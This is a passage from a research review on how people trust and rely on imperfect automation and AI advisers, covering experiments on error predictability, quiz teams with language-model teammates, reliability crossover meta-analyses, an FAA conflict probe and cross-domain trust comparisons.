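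The update raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 90%, and a worker who had learned nothing about Marvin earns more. A worker who knew its old faults loses nearly two-thirds of her earnings, because she now accepts bad advice on the squares and rejects good advice on the circles. Once she learns where Marvin now errs, she can earn $3.60. The harm is temporary if she can learn from her mistakes without losing too much, and does so before the next update.

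Bansal's group measures an update's backward compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example, it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. They recommend training new versions to avoid errors where users have learned to depend on the system, even if this makes the new versions slightly less accurate. If too much accuracy would be lost, Microsoft suggests explaining to users how the model has changed.

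Updates are a bigger problem for learned systems than for rule-based ones. An engineer who corrects one rule in a route planner knows roughly which routes will change, but retraining a network can alter its answers anywhere, and users can't tell from an overall accuracy figure where the new errors are. In Tan and colleagues' phone-inspection experiment, people who knew that their aid might get worse were slow to notice small declines. Users get even less warning of new errors when an update improves average accuracy.

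### Predictable errors in a real-time task

*Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research had compared different patterns of AI error. One exception is *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2020). In its experiment, thirty people, mostly postgraduate students, played a game in which they shot down missiles to protect cities. A software agent aimed the gun and participants fired it, but they could take over the aiming at any moment.

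Two good agents would each have hit about 70% of the missiles by themselves, and two poor ones about 30%. One agent in each pair always missed in the same direction, for example above and to the right, while the other's misses scattered in all directions. A fifth agent was nearly perfect. After each 90-second round, participants rated from 1 to 11 how far they could trust the agent.

| | Missiles destroyed | Seconds per round that the participant aimed | Trust |
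|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 64% | 25.1 | – |
| Good agent, misses in one direction | 82% | 5.3 | 7.8 |
| Good agent, scattered misses | 72% | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| Poor agent, misses in one direction | 60% | 24.2 | 2.2 |
| Poor agent, scattered misses | 58% | 27.7 | 2.2 |
| Nearly perfect agent | 98% | 1.0 | 10.6 |

Among the good agents, those with predictable errors did better on every measure. Participants trusted them more, left the aiming to them for longer, shot down more missiles and found the work less demanding. This supports Muir and Moray's finding that trust grows more readily when an error is constant. Jieun Lee's replication could not separate the effect of an error's predictability from that of its size. Daronnat and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the agents' performance in simulations before anyone played.

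However, the higher trust may have come from the better scores. Participants who know that the agent aims too high can wait for the right moment to fire, so they destroy more missiles and then rate an agent that seems to be doing well. The researchers did not ask participants to predict the agent's next miss, so it is unclear whether being able to predict errors raises trust when it doesn't also improve results.

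With the poor agents, predictability made no difference to trust, and any effect on the score was small. The comparison was also weaker for these agents, because the biased agent's aim scattered widely as well as missing in one direction, so its errors may not have been very predictable. Participants had worse combined scores for hits and wasted shots with either poor agent than alone, although they could override the agent throughout. The true harm was probably greater, because everyone played without an agent first and practice should have improved their scores in later rounds.

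Trust ratings in this game had a correlation of 0.80 with reliance, measured by how little participants did the aiming themselves. But the agents ranged from nearly perfect to poor, so the correlation mostly shows that people can tell a good agent from a bad one. The Army aviators, whose automation varied less, showed no such link between trust and reliance. A later article, *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (2021), appears to describe the same 30 people, so it shouldn't count as a replication.

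### Paying to use a tool that makes mistakes

Marvin and the missile agent each did one task, whereas people use generative AI, which produces text or images on request, for many. It sometimes fails at tasks people find easy and succeeds at ones they find hard, an uneven ability that researchers call a jagged frontier.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how a tool's errors affected 577 US adults' reliance on it. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams. It failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then saw a summary of its record and bid for the chance to use it, with a prize of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The price was set at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool, so participants did best to bid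 what they thought the chance was worth.

| Errors in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of the chance if the tool kept to its record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 |

Participants used the tool less when it had made more errors, as people do with simpler aids. But their bids fell by only six cents when the value of the chance they were bidding on fell by 20. Participants had to write the instructions themselves and might do it badly, which gave them reason to bid less than the full value. That would lower every bid, but it doesn't fully explain why such different error records led to such similar bids. In Lee and See's terms, dependence on the tool had poor resolution. Participants had seen the tool's error rate in a summary, so they can't simply have failed to notice it.

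The researchers expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, partly because these would make the tool seem unpredictable. The difference in bids was only about a cent and could be due to chance. But in the target-detection experiments of 2006, errors on easy trials did more harm to trust. Differences in what the experiments measured may explain some of the disagreement. In the diagram experiment, failures on simple diagrams also lowered people's stated expectations of AI slightly more, although they had no clear effect on bids.

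Anthis and colleagues suggest that it matters both whether a tool's errors follow the pattern the user expects and how clearly the user can see that pattern. People rely on a calculator without hesitation, though it is nothing like a person, because they know what it can do. In the experiment, the errors in each pattern all fell at one end of the difficulty scale, so both patterns were easy to see. If they are right, an AI doesn't need to fail where a person would, as long as people can tell where it will fail. The comparison of average bids doesn't settle whether the explanation is right, because someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple diagrams should have bid less for those and more for complex ones.

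### Language models as quiz teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people who were good at the task and cared about winning. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams and played 24 matches with 16 AI agents built on large language models. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, but they used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer ones have since overtaken, and the question writers had looked for topics that were difficult for AI. The results are therefore more useful as evidence about people than about the accuracy of current models.

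The matches tested two kinds of dependence. In the first, a team had to decide whether to let an AI answer without seeing its answer first. Any player or AI could interrupt a question to answer it, and a wrong answer lost the team points and shut the whole team out. Teams could silence an AI for the rest of the game. In one match, a question described a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to silence the AI.

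An AI's recent accuracy best predicted whether a team silenced it. Eight of the nine teams gained from silencing AIs, and those eight captured 79% of the points they could have gained with perfect foresight. Teams acted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%, and their timing was further off when they were early. Silenced AIs still gave advice on other questions, so teams could distrust an AI's judgment of when to answer and still use its knowledge, which Lee and See would call specificity.

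The second kind of dependence was compliance. On bonus questions, a team first agreed on an answer, then saw the answers of two AIs with their stated confidence and explanations, and then gave a final answer. Teams were right 42.8% of the time before seeing the AIs' answers and 81.7% of the time after. Picking one of the two AIs at random would have been right 59.4% of the time, and always picking a correct AI when there was one would have been right 77.6% of the time. Teams and AIs together therefore did better than either could alone, which is uncommon. They did so because each side knew things the other didn't, and the players could often recognise a right answer they hadn't thought of.

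In the paper's headline figures, teams missed 3.9% of opportunities and were misled 1.7% of the time. The first rate covers decisions in which the team began wrong and at least one AI had the right answer, and the team missed the opportunity if it kept its own answer. The second covers decisions in which the team began right and at least one AI was wrong, and the team was misled if it switched. The paper counts 998 cases of the first kind and 666 of the second, which makes about 39 missed opportunities and 11 misled decisions. But a team can't begin both right and wrong, so the two groups should add up to no more than the 1,440 decisions in total, and they add up to 1,664. Both kinds of mistake were evidently rare, but the exact rates are doubtful.

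The average of 3.9% also conceals a large difference between teams that were sure of their first answer and teams that were not.

| Team began wrong, at least one AI was right | Cases | Team kept its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Team unsure | 820 | 1.1% |
| Team confident | 178 | 16.9% |
| Team confident, and one AI gave the same wrong answer | 21 | 81.0% |

Most of the opportunities were easy to take because the team had no good answer of its own. This fits the rule from plant control that people weigh their trust in automation against their self-confidence. Gor and colleagues attribute the high figure in the last row to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. That may be too harsh, because a team that agrees with one of two AIs has a two-to-one majority, as people did in the X-ray screening experiment when their advisers disagreed. Sticking with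 the majority is a mistake only if the majority is usually wrong, and we can't tell that from the table because it includes only cases in which the majority was wrong.

When the AIs disagreed with each other or with the players, choosing the answer with the higher stated confidence was barely better than choosing at random. Each agent calculated its confidence differently, so 93% from one and 87% from another were not comparable. Players seem to have realised this, because they rarely chose an answer based on its stated confidence. By contrast, the students who searched radar images in Spain and Bliss's experiment followed stated confidence closely, but they had a single aid whose figures were accurate.

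Explanations had more influence, though players tended to respond to the wrong features. They favoured explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question. Correct answers were more likely to come with explanations that showed coherent reasoning and an understanding of what the question asked. Citing specific clues from the question was among the best predictors of whether an answer was correct and of whether players would choose it. Nobody varied the explanations experimentally, so the agents that cited clues may simply have been better.

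The players improved with practice. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one 27% of the time in the early rounds and 75% by the end. The players were experts who got immediate feedback over about two hours of play. In Raees and Papangelis' review, where nearly all the studies tested novices, design changes meant to get people to follow only correct advice helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

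### Accuracy and consistency in current models

A user can learn where a model fails only if it fails in the same places each time. Most benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, give little information about whether it does, because they measure how often a model is right on one try, or whether it is right at least once in several.

The benchmark in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests whether a model can solve an elementary task consistently across repeated tries and closely related versions of the task. The paper notes that language models can still fail at tasks people consider simple. It argues that people can use these models for critical or time-sensitive work only if they are confident the models will not fail.

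Consistency matters as well as accuracy, as two imaginary models illustrate. Both are right 97% of the time on a single try. One always fails the same three questions in every 100, so it would still score 97% if it had to answer each question correctly five times in a row. The other has a 3% chance of failing any question on any try, so it would get all five tries right on only 86% of questions (0.97⁵). Users could find out which questions to check with the first model, but not with the second, however long they worked with it.

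Whether an AI system makes an error can also depend on how a question is worded. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can fail at riddles when someone rephrases them. This resembles the mismatch Bansal and colleagues described, in which a model handles cases differently even though they look identical to the user. A user learns less from a few correct answers by such a model than from a few by a conventional program, which gives the same answer each time.

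Inconsistency can help users, though. If a model gives different answers to the same question, the user knows that at least one is wrong. Users get no such warning from a model that always makes the same mistake. The quiz teams treated disagreement between AIs as a similar warning. When both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, but when the AIs disagreed, teams switched only 45% of the time, even if one was right.

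*Humanity's First Exam* tested only models, so it doesn't show whether inconsistency lowers people's trust in a model or changes how much they depend on it. The closest evidence about people comes from the version of the assembly-line task in which Marvin could be wrong about any object. Workers in that version hardly learned when to accept its advice. However, Marvin was wrong about 15% of the objects outside its main weakness. If a model's errors are much rarer than that, a sensible user may stop looking for a pattern and either accept everything or check everything, depending on how serious a mistake would be.

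In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) cite a 2025 study, *ChatBench*, which found that a model's accuracy alone does not predict the accuracy of a person working with it. They also cite evidence that skill at working with AI is distinct from skill at working alone.

Very capable models create the opposite problem. If a model can do the whole task, a person who copies its answers will score as well as one who checks each of them carefully, so the joint score measures only the model. Peh and colleagues therefore advise measuring how well copying alone would score before testing people on a task, and repeating the measurement whenever the model changes. The same check would help in experiments on dependence, where a high joint score can come from good judgment or from simply copying the model.

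## Pooled analyses: how reliable is reliable enough

An army choosing a sight with target-recognition software needs to know how often the software must be right to be worth having. Pooled analyses, or meta-analyses, estimate this threshold by combining results from many experiments.

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as seconds or targets found, so the analyst first converts each result into an effect size. A common one is Cohen's *d*:

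$$d = \frac{\text{average with the aid} - \text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

If people find 70 targets alone and 75 with an aid, and their scores have a standard deviation of 10, *d* is 0.5, which is conventionally a moderate effect. The analyst then plots each effect against the aid's reliability and fits a straight line. The crossover point is the reliability at which the line passes through zero.

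Both steps can hide differences between tasks. The same gain of five targets would give a *d* of 2.5 if the standard deviation were 2, so an effect can look large only because the participants' scores varied little. If beginners at one task benefit from any aid that is more than 50% reliable, while experts at another need 90%, a line through both sets of results might cross zero at 70%, which is wrong for both groups.

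### Where the 70% rule comes from

The usual figure for the crossover point, 70%, comes from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* by Wickens and Dixon (2007). According to *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), Wickens and Dixon based the figure only on experiments in which participants had all the raw data that the aid had and knew, from training or a warning, that the aid could be wrong. Each experiment also had to compare an imperfect aid with no aid, and its published account had to give enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability.

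Under the first condition, the rule applies to a sight that searches the same picture the soldier sees, but not to a friend-or-foe identifier, which receives a signal the soldier can't see.

Rein and colleagues count 16 studies that met the conditions, though other accounts give 20. Their count is slightly off, because they say they kept nine of the 16 for a new analysis but name eight that they dropped, which would make 17. The studies supplied 35 comparisons between an aid and no aid. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if the aid significantly improved performance, -1 if it significantly harmed it, and 0 if there was no significant difference. A few comparisons scored 2 or -2. The line through these scores crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

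This scoring ignores how much each aid helped or harmed. It also depends on the number of participants, since a gain that is statistically significant with 100 people may not be with ten. A small study of a useful aid could therefore score 0, the same as a large study of a useless one.

### A stricter reanalysis

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with effect sizes. They added three studies and dropped several that had no proper comparison with unaided performance, including Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's 1993 experiment on complacency. That left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. The line through them was

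$$d = 7.11 \times \text{reliability} - 4.64$$

which crosses zero at 65%. It predicts a small to moderate harm from a 60% reliable aid (*d* = -0.37) and a large benefit from an 80% reliable one (*d* = 1.05). But reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in the effects. The comparisons with aids between 60% and 70% reliable show how much else mattered:

| Task | Participants | Aid's reliability | Effects on performance (*d*) |
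|---|---|---|---|
| Searching artificial displays | Not stated | 67% | 2.89 and 3.23 |
| Flying a helicopter | Pilots | 70% | 0.00 and 0.97 |
| Air traffic control | Certified controllers | 67% | 0.07 |
| Operating a drone | Pilots and students | 64% | -0.78 to -0.42 |
| Steering while watching a gauge | Students | 60% | -2.37 to 0.37 |

To estimate the uncertainty in the crossover point, the researchers drew a million random samples of 34 from their 34 comparisons, allowing repeats, and fitted a line to each. The middle 95% of the crossover points ran from 39% to 72%. Two results from a visual search experiment, in which a 95% reliable aid had effects of 5.78 and 6.46, had an especially strong influence on the original line. Without them, the crossover point fell to 62%.

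Even the wide interval probably understates the uncertainty. The researchers sampled individual comparisons as if each were independent, but a single study contributed up to six of them. All nine negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, on similar tasks. The other ten studies found no harm at any level of reliability they tested, so they provide no crossover point. If the researchers had drawn whole studies at random, about one sample in nine would have contained neither of those two studies, and so no negative effects ((10/12)¹² = 0.11).

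One of these two studies is Dixon, Wickens and McCarley's joystick experiment, and the other used a drone simulation. In both, the aid helped with a secondary task. The best-supported version of the rule is therefore narrow: an aid that is right less than about two-thirds of the time can worsen the performance of people who are monitoring something while they do more important work.

The analysis also tested whether simpler measures could predict how much an aid helped. Neither the hit rate nor the positive predictive value reliably did. A higher false-alarm rate seemed to go with a smaller benefit, but the trend reversed when the researchers removed four extreme results. Neither trend was statistically significant. These results don't show that false alarms are harmless, because the studies also differed in their tasks, their base rates and how much else participants had to do.

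### Counting correct silences

Rein and colleagues wanted a crossover point so they could judge the FAA's Conflict Probe, software that warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes before two aircraft are likely to come too close. Its warnings appeared only on the assistant controller's display, and the FAA was considering showing them to the radar controller too. Controllers generally thought it gave too many false alarms.

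FAA engineers had tested improved versions on recorded traffic from the Washington control centre. They changed the flights' times to create conflicts, in which two aircraft came within five nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. They counted any pair that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet as an encounter, which gave about 17,000. A similar test in Chicago used about 11,000 encounters and slightly wider limits.

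The probe's reliability depended almost entirely on whether its correct silences counted:

| | Washington | Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| All correct silences counted | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| No correct silences counted | 19.2% | 24.4% |

These are the best results from the improved versions. The probe is far above both crossover points on the first measure and far below both on the second.

For example, suppose 100 of 10,000 encounters are conflicts, and the probe has a 91% hit rate and a 3.5% false-alarm rate, both close to the Washington results.

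| | Conflict | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 91 | 347 |
| Silence | 9 | 9,553 |

The probe is right in 9,644 of the 10,000 cases, or 96%. If the 9,553 correct silences are excluded, it is right in 91 of the remaining 447, or 20%. Most of those silences concern aircraft that no controller would have worried about, such as a pair 24 miles apart. If 570 of them involved aircraft close enough to concern a controller, and only those were counted, the probe's reliability would be 65%. If 740 did, it would be 70%. So the engineers could move the same software across the line by changing their definition of an encounter.

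The improvements to the probe were also easy to miss in the overall reliability figure. In Washington, they raised reliability from 91.8% to 96.4%, counting all correct silences. The positive predictive value nearly doubled, from 10.5% to 19.8%, so controllers would get about four false alarms for each true one instead of about nine. Rein and colleagues thought this measure would mean the most to controllers, but the pooled studies provided no minimum value for it. Controllers' responses to real alerts are better evidence of what they will tolerate.

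The pooled studies have the same problem as the probe. Some counted no correct silences, while in others correct silences made up as much as 95% of all events. The 65% crossover point is therefore an average of different quantities all called "reliability". In one study, an aid counted as 95% reliable although it detected only 40% of targets.

### Whether one figure can fit every task

Even with a consistent definition of reliability, the crossover point should depend on how good people are without the aid. Suppose a person answers yes-or-no questions and is right a share *u* of the time. The aid is right a share *r* of the time, and its errors are independent of the person's. When they disagree, the person switches to the aid's answer a share *f* of the time, with no idea which of them is right. The person's score with the aid is then

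$$(1-f)\,u + f\,r$$

This is higher than *u*, the person's own accuracy, only if *r* is higher than *u*. A 70% reliable aid helps a novice who is right 60% of the time, but a 90% reliable aid makes an expert who is right 95% of the time less accurate.

People who know when they are unsure can benefit from an aid that is less accurate than they are overall. Suppose the expert is certain, and right, in 80% of cases and is right in three-quarters of the rest, which gives the same 95%. An aid that is 85% reliable on every kind of case would raise the expert's score to 97% if the expert followed it only when unsure. The crossover point for this expert is 75%, the expert's own accuracy when unsure.

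Rein and colleagues had a similar worry about air traffic control. Most of the pooled studies used people with no expertise in the task, who had much room to improve, whereas an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might only hinder a skilled controller. The one study of certified controllers provides little evidence of this. A 67% reliable aid made almost no difference to them, and a 75% reliable one helped (*d* = 0.49). But the first aid made only misses and the second only false alarms, so the type of error may explain the difference as well as reliability does.

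Studies differ on whether misses or false alarms do more harm. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), had student pilots steer a cursor while watching a traffic display for possible collisions. In both of their experiments, the simple version of the alert was right about 75% of the time. In the first, it made ten misses and ten false alarms in 80 events, and in the second, four misses and 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and steered better. Because the two alerts were tested in separate experiments, other differences could have contributed. Dixon and colleagues had found the opposite in their joystick experiment, where frequent false alarms did more harm than frequent misses.

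Which of the two 75% reliable alerts is better also depends on how harmful each type of error is. If a pilot always obeyed the alert and a miss were five times as bad as a false alarm, the first alert's errors would add up to 60 units of harm and the second's to 36. If a false alarm were instead twice as bad as a miss, the totals would be 30 and 36. In Monfort and colleagues' tank-search task, an aid's misses did no harm even when it was only 25% reliable.

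There is still a case for 70% as a rule of thumb. Two methods of analysis gave similar figures, although they were not independent because they shared nine studies. More importantly, Wickens and Colcombe cite evidence that people may go on depending on an aid whose reliability has fallen below about 75%, even when they would do better without it, so a designer can't assume that users will disregard a poor aid. Early in design, before anyone has tested the aid with users, a figure near 70% is a sensible warning that it may do harm. The figure is much less useful for approving an aid, because an aid above 70% may still perform worse than a skilled person.

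Performing better with an aid than without one is also a low standard. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* describes a test much like Bartlett and McCarley's, with an aid that was quite good at telling signals from noise and reported how certain it was of each judgment. People using the aid scored close to the predictions of the least efficient statistical models, and they used its judgments much less effectively than people working in pairs use each other's. An aid can therefore be well above the crossover point while its users miss most of the benefit it could provide.

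### Reliability and trust in the pooled studies

A separate series of meta-analyses covers trust, which none of these figures concerns. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies of robots and left out those of decision aids. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) extended the work to automation in general. Both report correlations with trust and the size of differences found in experiments, the latter on a scale like Cohen's *d*.

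| Influence on trust | Robots, correlation | Robots, experiments | Automation, correlation | Automation, experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The machine | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| Its performance | 0.34 | 0.71 | – | – |
| Its other attributes | 0.03 | 0.47 | – | – |
| The user | 0.09 | -0.02 | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| The setting | 0.11 | 0.47 | – | – |

In the 2011 analysis, "performance" includes reliability, false-alarm rate and failure rate, while "attributes" includes a robot's personality, closeness and resemblance to a human. Performance has the largest effects, which supports the view that trust depends heavily on reliability. However, the experimental figure of 0.71 is based on only two studies. The correlation of 0.34 is based on five studies, and chance accounts for only about 3% of the variation between them. Performance evidently mattered much more in some settings than in others,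 which the average does not show.

The 2011 figures are weak evidence that users' characteristics don't matter. The experimental figure for users, -0.02, also comes from two studies, with effects of 0.01 and -0.88. They average to -0.02 only if the second study gets about 3% of the weight, which seems too little. In the 2016 analysis, the user had nearly as large an effect in experiments as the machine did.

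Hancock and colleagues searched for studies of predictability but published no separate effect size for it, so their results can't show how much predictability adds to trust beyond the effect of reliability. Daronnat and colleagues' missile game suggests that it can add a lot.

Later analyses found more influences on trust. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (2021), an update by Hancock's group, found significant influences from the robot, the user and the setting. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, which Kaplan and colleagues published online in 2021 and in print in 2023, pooled 65 articles and found the same for AI. Reliability predicted trust in AI, but so did resemblance to a human and some other influences that had no bearing on how well the AI worked. A designer could therefore raise trust without improving the system. In *Trust in AI*, a talk on these results, Hancock (2021) warned that people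 could use the model to increase trust even in malevolent systems. He also called the rigorous research on trust in AI "threadbare".

*A meta-analysis of vulnerability and trust in human-robot interaction* (2024) recommends that research on building trust concentrate on robot performance when users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. This fits Lee and See's definition, in which trust matters only under uncertainty. The statistical support is weak, however. The model that treated each kind of vulnerability separately was significant, but the model that compared them was not, so the analysis doesn't establish that performance matters more in uncertain situations than in others.

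A much larger analysis, *From Tools to Agents*, combines 287 effect sizes from more than 119,000 people to examine what influences whether people accept AI, including the AI's capability. However, someone can accept a system as a convenience without trusting it with anything important.

### How closely dependence follows trust

Designers cannot assume that people who report more trust in automation than others will also depend on it more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. The Army aviators therefore look typical in this respect, while the missile game's correlation of 0.80 looks exceptional. In experiments that varied an aid's reliability, higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

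The low correlation also casts doubt on studies that infer trust from behaviour. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, argues that researchers often treat trust and behaviour as interchangeable, in work such as Spain and Bliss's radar experiment and Lyons and Stokes's study of route choice. The habit persists in research on AI. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) notes that researchers have used the number of times people follow an AI's predictions to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance. A meta-analysis that included such studies as evidence that trust leads to dependence would partly be correlating dependence with itself.

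*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a three-item trust scale that predicted whether people intended to rely on an AI, but people may not act as they intend. It adds that a high or low trust score can't show whether someone has good judgment, because that also requires their actions to match the risk of the task.

The correlation may be low partly because people weigh their trust in automation against their confidence in themselves. In Patton's own experiments, people managed a simulated warehouse or looked for hostile ships, and could choose whether to use automation. They used it more when their trust was high relative to their self-confidence, as Gao and Lee's model predicts. How hard the work felt also affected how much they used it.

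The slower rise in dependence isn't necessarily a mistake either. If a pilot already responds to every alert from an 80% reliable system because a collision would be so serious, he can't respond to a larger share of alerts from a more reliable version, however much more he trusts it.

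## Direct comparisons between domains, devices and users

Drivers in the Seattle traffic experiment regained some trust after getting wrong information, whereas students searching for camouflaged soldiers came to distrust even a reliable aid. The two experiments differed not only in domain but also in who took part, how hard the task was, how often the aid was wrong and what its errors looked like. Any of these other differences could explain the contrast, even if people forgive bad traffic information no more readily than bad target detection.

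Pooling more experiments doesn't solve the problem, because the same features tend to occur together. Pak and colleagues point out that of the 127 experiments in Hoff and Bashir's review, 31 used combat identification aids and only seven used route planners. Identifying a vehicle is usually a yes-or-no judgment that produces misses and false alarms, while a route is only better or worse than another. The kind of judgment alone could explain a difference in trust between the two sets of experiments. To isolate the effect of domain, researchers have to give similar people similarly reliable aids in several domains.

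### Sixteen stories about everyday devices

Pak and colleagues used short stories to compare trust across domains and groups of users. Their participants were 59 students, 53 cadets at the US Military Academy and 36 adults aged about 70 on average. Everyone read 16 stories, which covered every combination of four domains (consumer electronics, banking, transport and health), two levels of reliability and two kinds of automation. Information automation only tells the user something, while decision automation chooses or carries out an action.

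In one story, a pacemaker adjusts a woman's heart rate to her activity and works well for six months. In another, a rancher's weather radio is supposed to warn of storms within 15 miles but sounds the alarm for a storm more than 500 miles away. After each story, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the character should trust the technology.

| Average trust | Students | Cadets | Older adults |
|---|---|---|---|
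| More reliable | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Less reliable | 3.5 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Information automation | 4.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 |
| Decision automation | 4.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| Consumer electronics | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Transport | 5.0 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| Banking | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Health | 4.0 | 4.4 | 3.8 |

User group, domain, kind of automation and reliability interacted in their effect on trust, but this four-way interaction was small (partial eta squared = 0.06). The interactions of user group with kind of automation (0.74) and with reliability (0.57) were much larger. Effect sizes were 0.36 for domain by itself and 0.24 for its interaction with user group.

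Only the students trusted reliable devices significantly more than unreliable ones. The cadets' trust depended instead on whether a device informs or acts, most of all in health, where they rated their trust in information devices at 6.2 and in decision devices at 2.7. Students and older adults trusted electronics and transport more than banking and health, but the cadets' trust did not differ significantly by domain.

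Pak and colleagues suggest that cadets ignored reliability because military culture teaches them to trust teammates and authority. They also suggest that cadets distrusted decision automation because they associate it with combat systems, where mistakes have grave consequences. The first explanation implies more trust in automation, while the second implies less. The researchers measured neither military culture nor experience with combat systems.

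The stories are a weakness. Participants didn't use any of the devices, so the ratings show what they thought someone else should trust after reading about one success or failure. Each combination also had only one story, with its own device, so people's feelings about a device could be mistaken for an effect of reliability. For example, among the health devices that make decisions, the reliable one was a pacemaker and the unreliable one was an insulin pump. The paper also lists the pacemaker as unreliable and the weather radio as reliable, the reverse of the stories it quotes.

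It is also odd that the cadets responded to the kind of automation about as strongly as the students responded to reliability, while each group ignored the feature that mattered to the other. Cadets may judge technology differently from students, but mislabelled answers in one group would produce a similar pattern. Repeating the study with several devices for each combination would help to settle this.

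If the result holds, it is a serious problem for combat research that relies on students. The studies of Army drone operators and aviators provide some support for it, as these participants also showed little overall response to differences in reliability. However, both studies were small and measured different things.

### Loans, X-rays and chemical containers

Three online experiments in 2020 and 2021 came closer to real use, because participants received advice and then made a decision. In one, they decided how much to lend to fictional applicants. In another, they estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was suspiciously bright. In the third, they estimated how much of an image was orange, which supposedly showed how reactive a chemical container's contents were. The advice came from an AI, a conventional decision aid or an experienced human colleague, and everyone read that their adviser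 was more than 90% reliable. For half the participants, one of the ten recommendations was obviously wrong.

The final samples included 823 people. They rated their trust on a scale from 0 to 100, and their willingness to have such an adviser alone judge their own case on a scale from 1 to 7. For the second rating in the chemical task, they imagined living near the storage site.

| | Loans | X-rays | Containers |
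|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in human colleague | 84.7 | 82.6 | 78.8 |
| Trust in AI | 76.4 | 65.7 | 66.8 |
| Trust in conventional aid | 78.3 | 69.6 | 67.1 |
| Willing to be judged by human | 2.8 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Willing to be judged by AI | 3.7 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| Willing to be judged by conventional aid | 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

In all three tasks, people trusted the human more than either machine and did not clearly distinguish between the AI and the conventional aid. The bad recommendation reduced trust in the machines no more than it reduced trust in the human. This contradicts the "perfect automation" account, in which people judge a machine's errors more harshly than a human's. One reason may be that the human was an experienced colleague, whereas some of the Fort Sill students compared the machine with a previous participant.

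People trusted their adviser more with loans (79.7 on average) than with X-rays (72.7) or containers (70.9), and the bad recommendation clearly lowered trust only with X-rays and containers. Those two tasks were nearly identical, with the same percentages to estimate, and their trust ratings did not differ detectably. The work itself may therefore matter more than whether it is called medical or industrial. The researchers also suggest that lending seemed less risky. Each person took part in only one experiment, and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the three experiments, though all came from the same pool within six months.

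Trust was highest in the loan task, but people followed bad advice least often there. About 13% of those who received the obviously wrong loan recommendation followed it exactly, compared with 21% for X-rays and 17% for containers, perhaps because a full loan to someone with no job and large debts is an easy mistake to spot. The researchers excluded everyone who followed the wrong recommendation exactly. These people may have been especially trusting, and they were removed only from the groups that saw an error, so the experiments may overstate how much an error reduces trust.

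The accuracy people require of an adviser is separate from how much they trust it. In *How Much Reliability Is Enough?*, Appelganc, Rieger and colleagues (2022) asked 300 people how reliable an adviser must be in loan and X-ray tasks to count as "highly reliable". For an adviser they would work with, people set the same standard for a human, an AI and a conventional aid. Yet they trusted the human more, so their trust must have rested on something besides accuracy. When the adviser would be evaluating them, they required an AI to be more reliable than a human. This is compatible with preferring to be judged by a machine, because someone can want an unbiased judge and still hold it to a higher standard.

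Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, compared how people judge AI-assisted human experts in medical scanning and academic advising. They showed 166 people a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot, then combined the results with data from 157 people in an earlier study of advising. In both domains, people thought less of an expert who made mistakes. The researchers detected no difference between the domains in the size of this effect, but they note that this doesn't prove it was the same.

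How the AI was involved mattered more in medicine than in academic advising. People rated the technician's expertise at 5.7 out of 7 when an AI checked the scan automatically and 4.6 when there was no AI. The equivalent ratings for academic advisers were 5.7 and 5.9. But the technician without AI had to consult a reference book twice during the scan, which may have made them look inexperienced. The studies also differed in format as well as subject, since the medical study used a video and the advising study was interactive.

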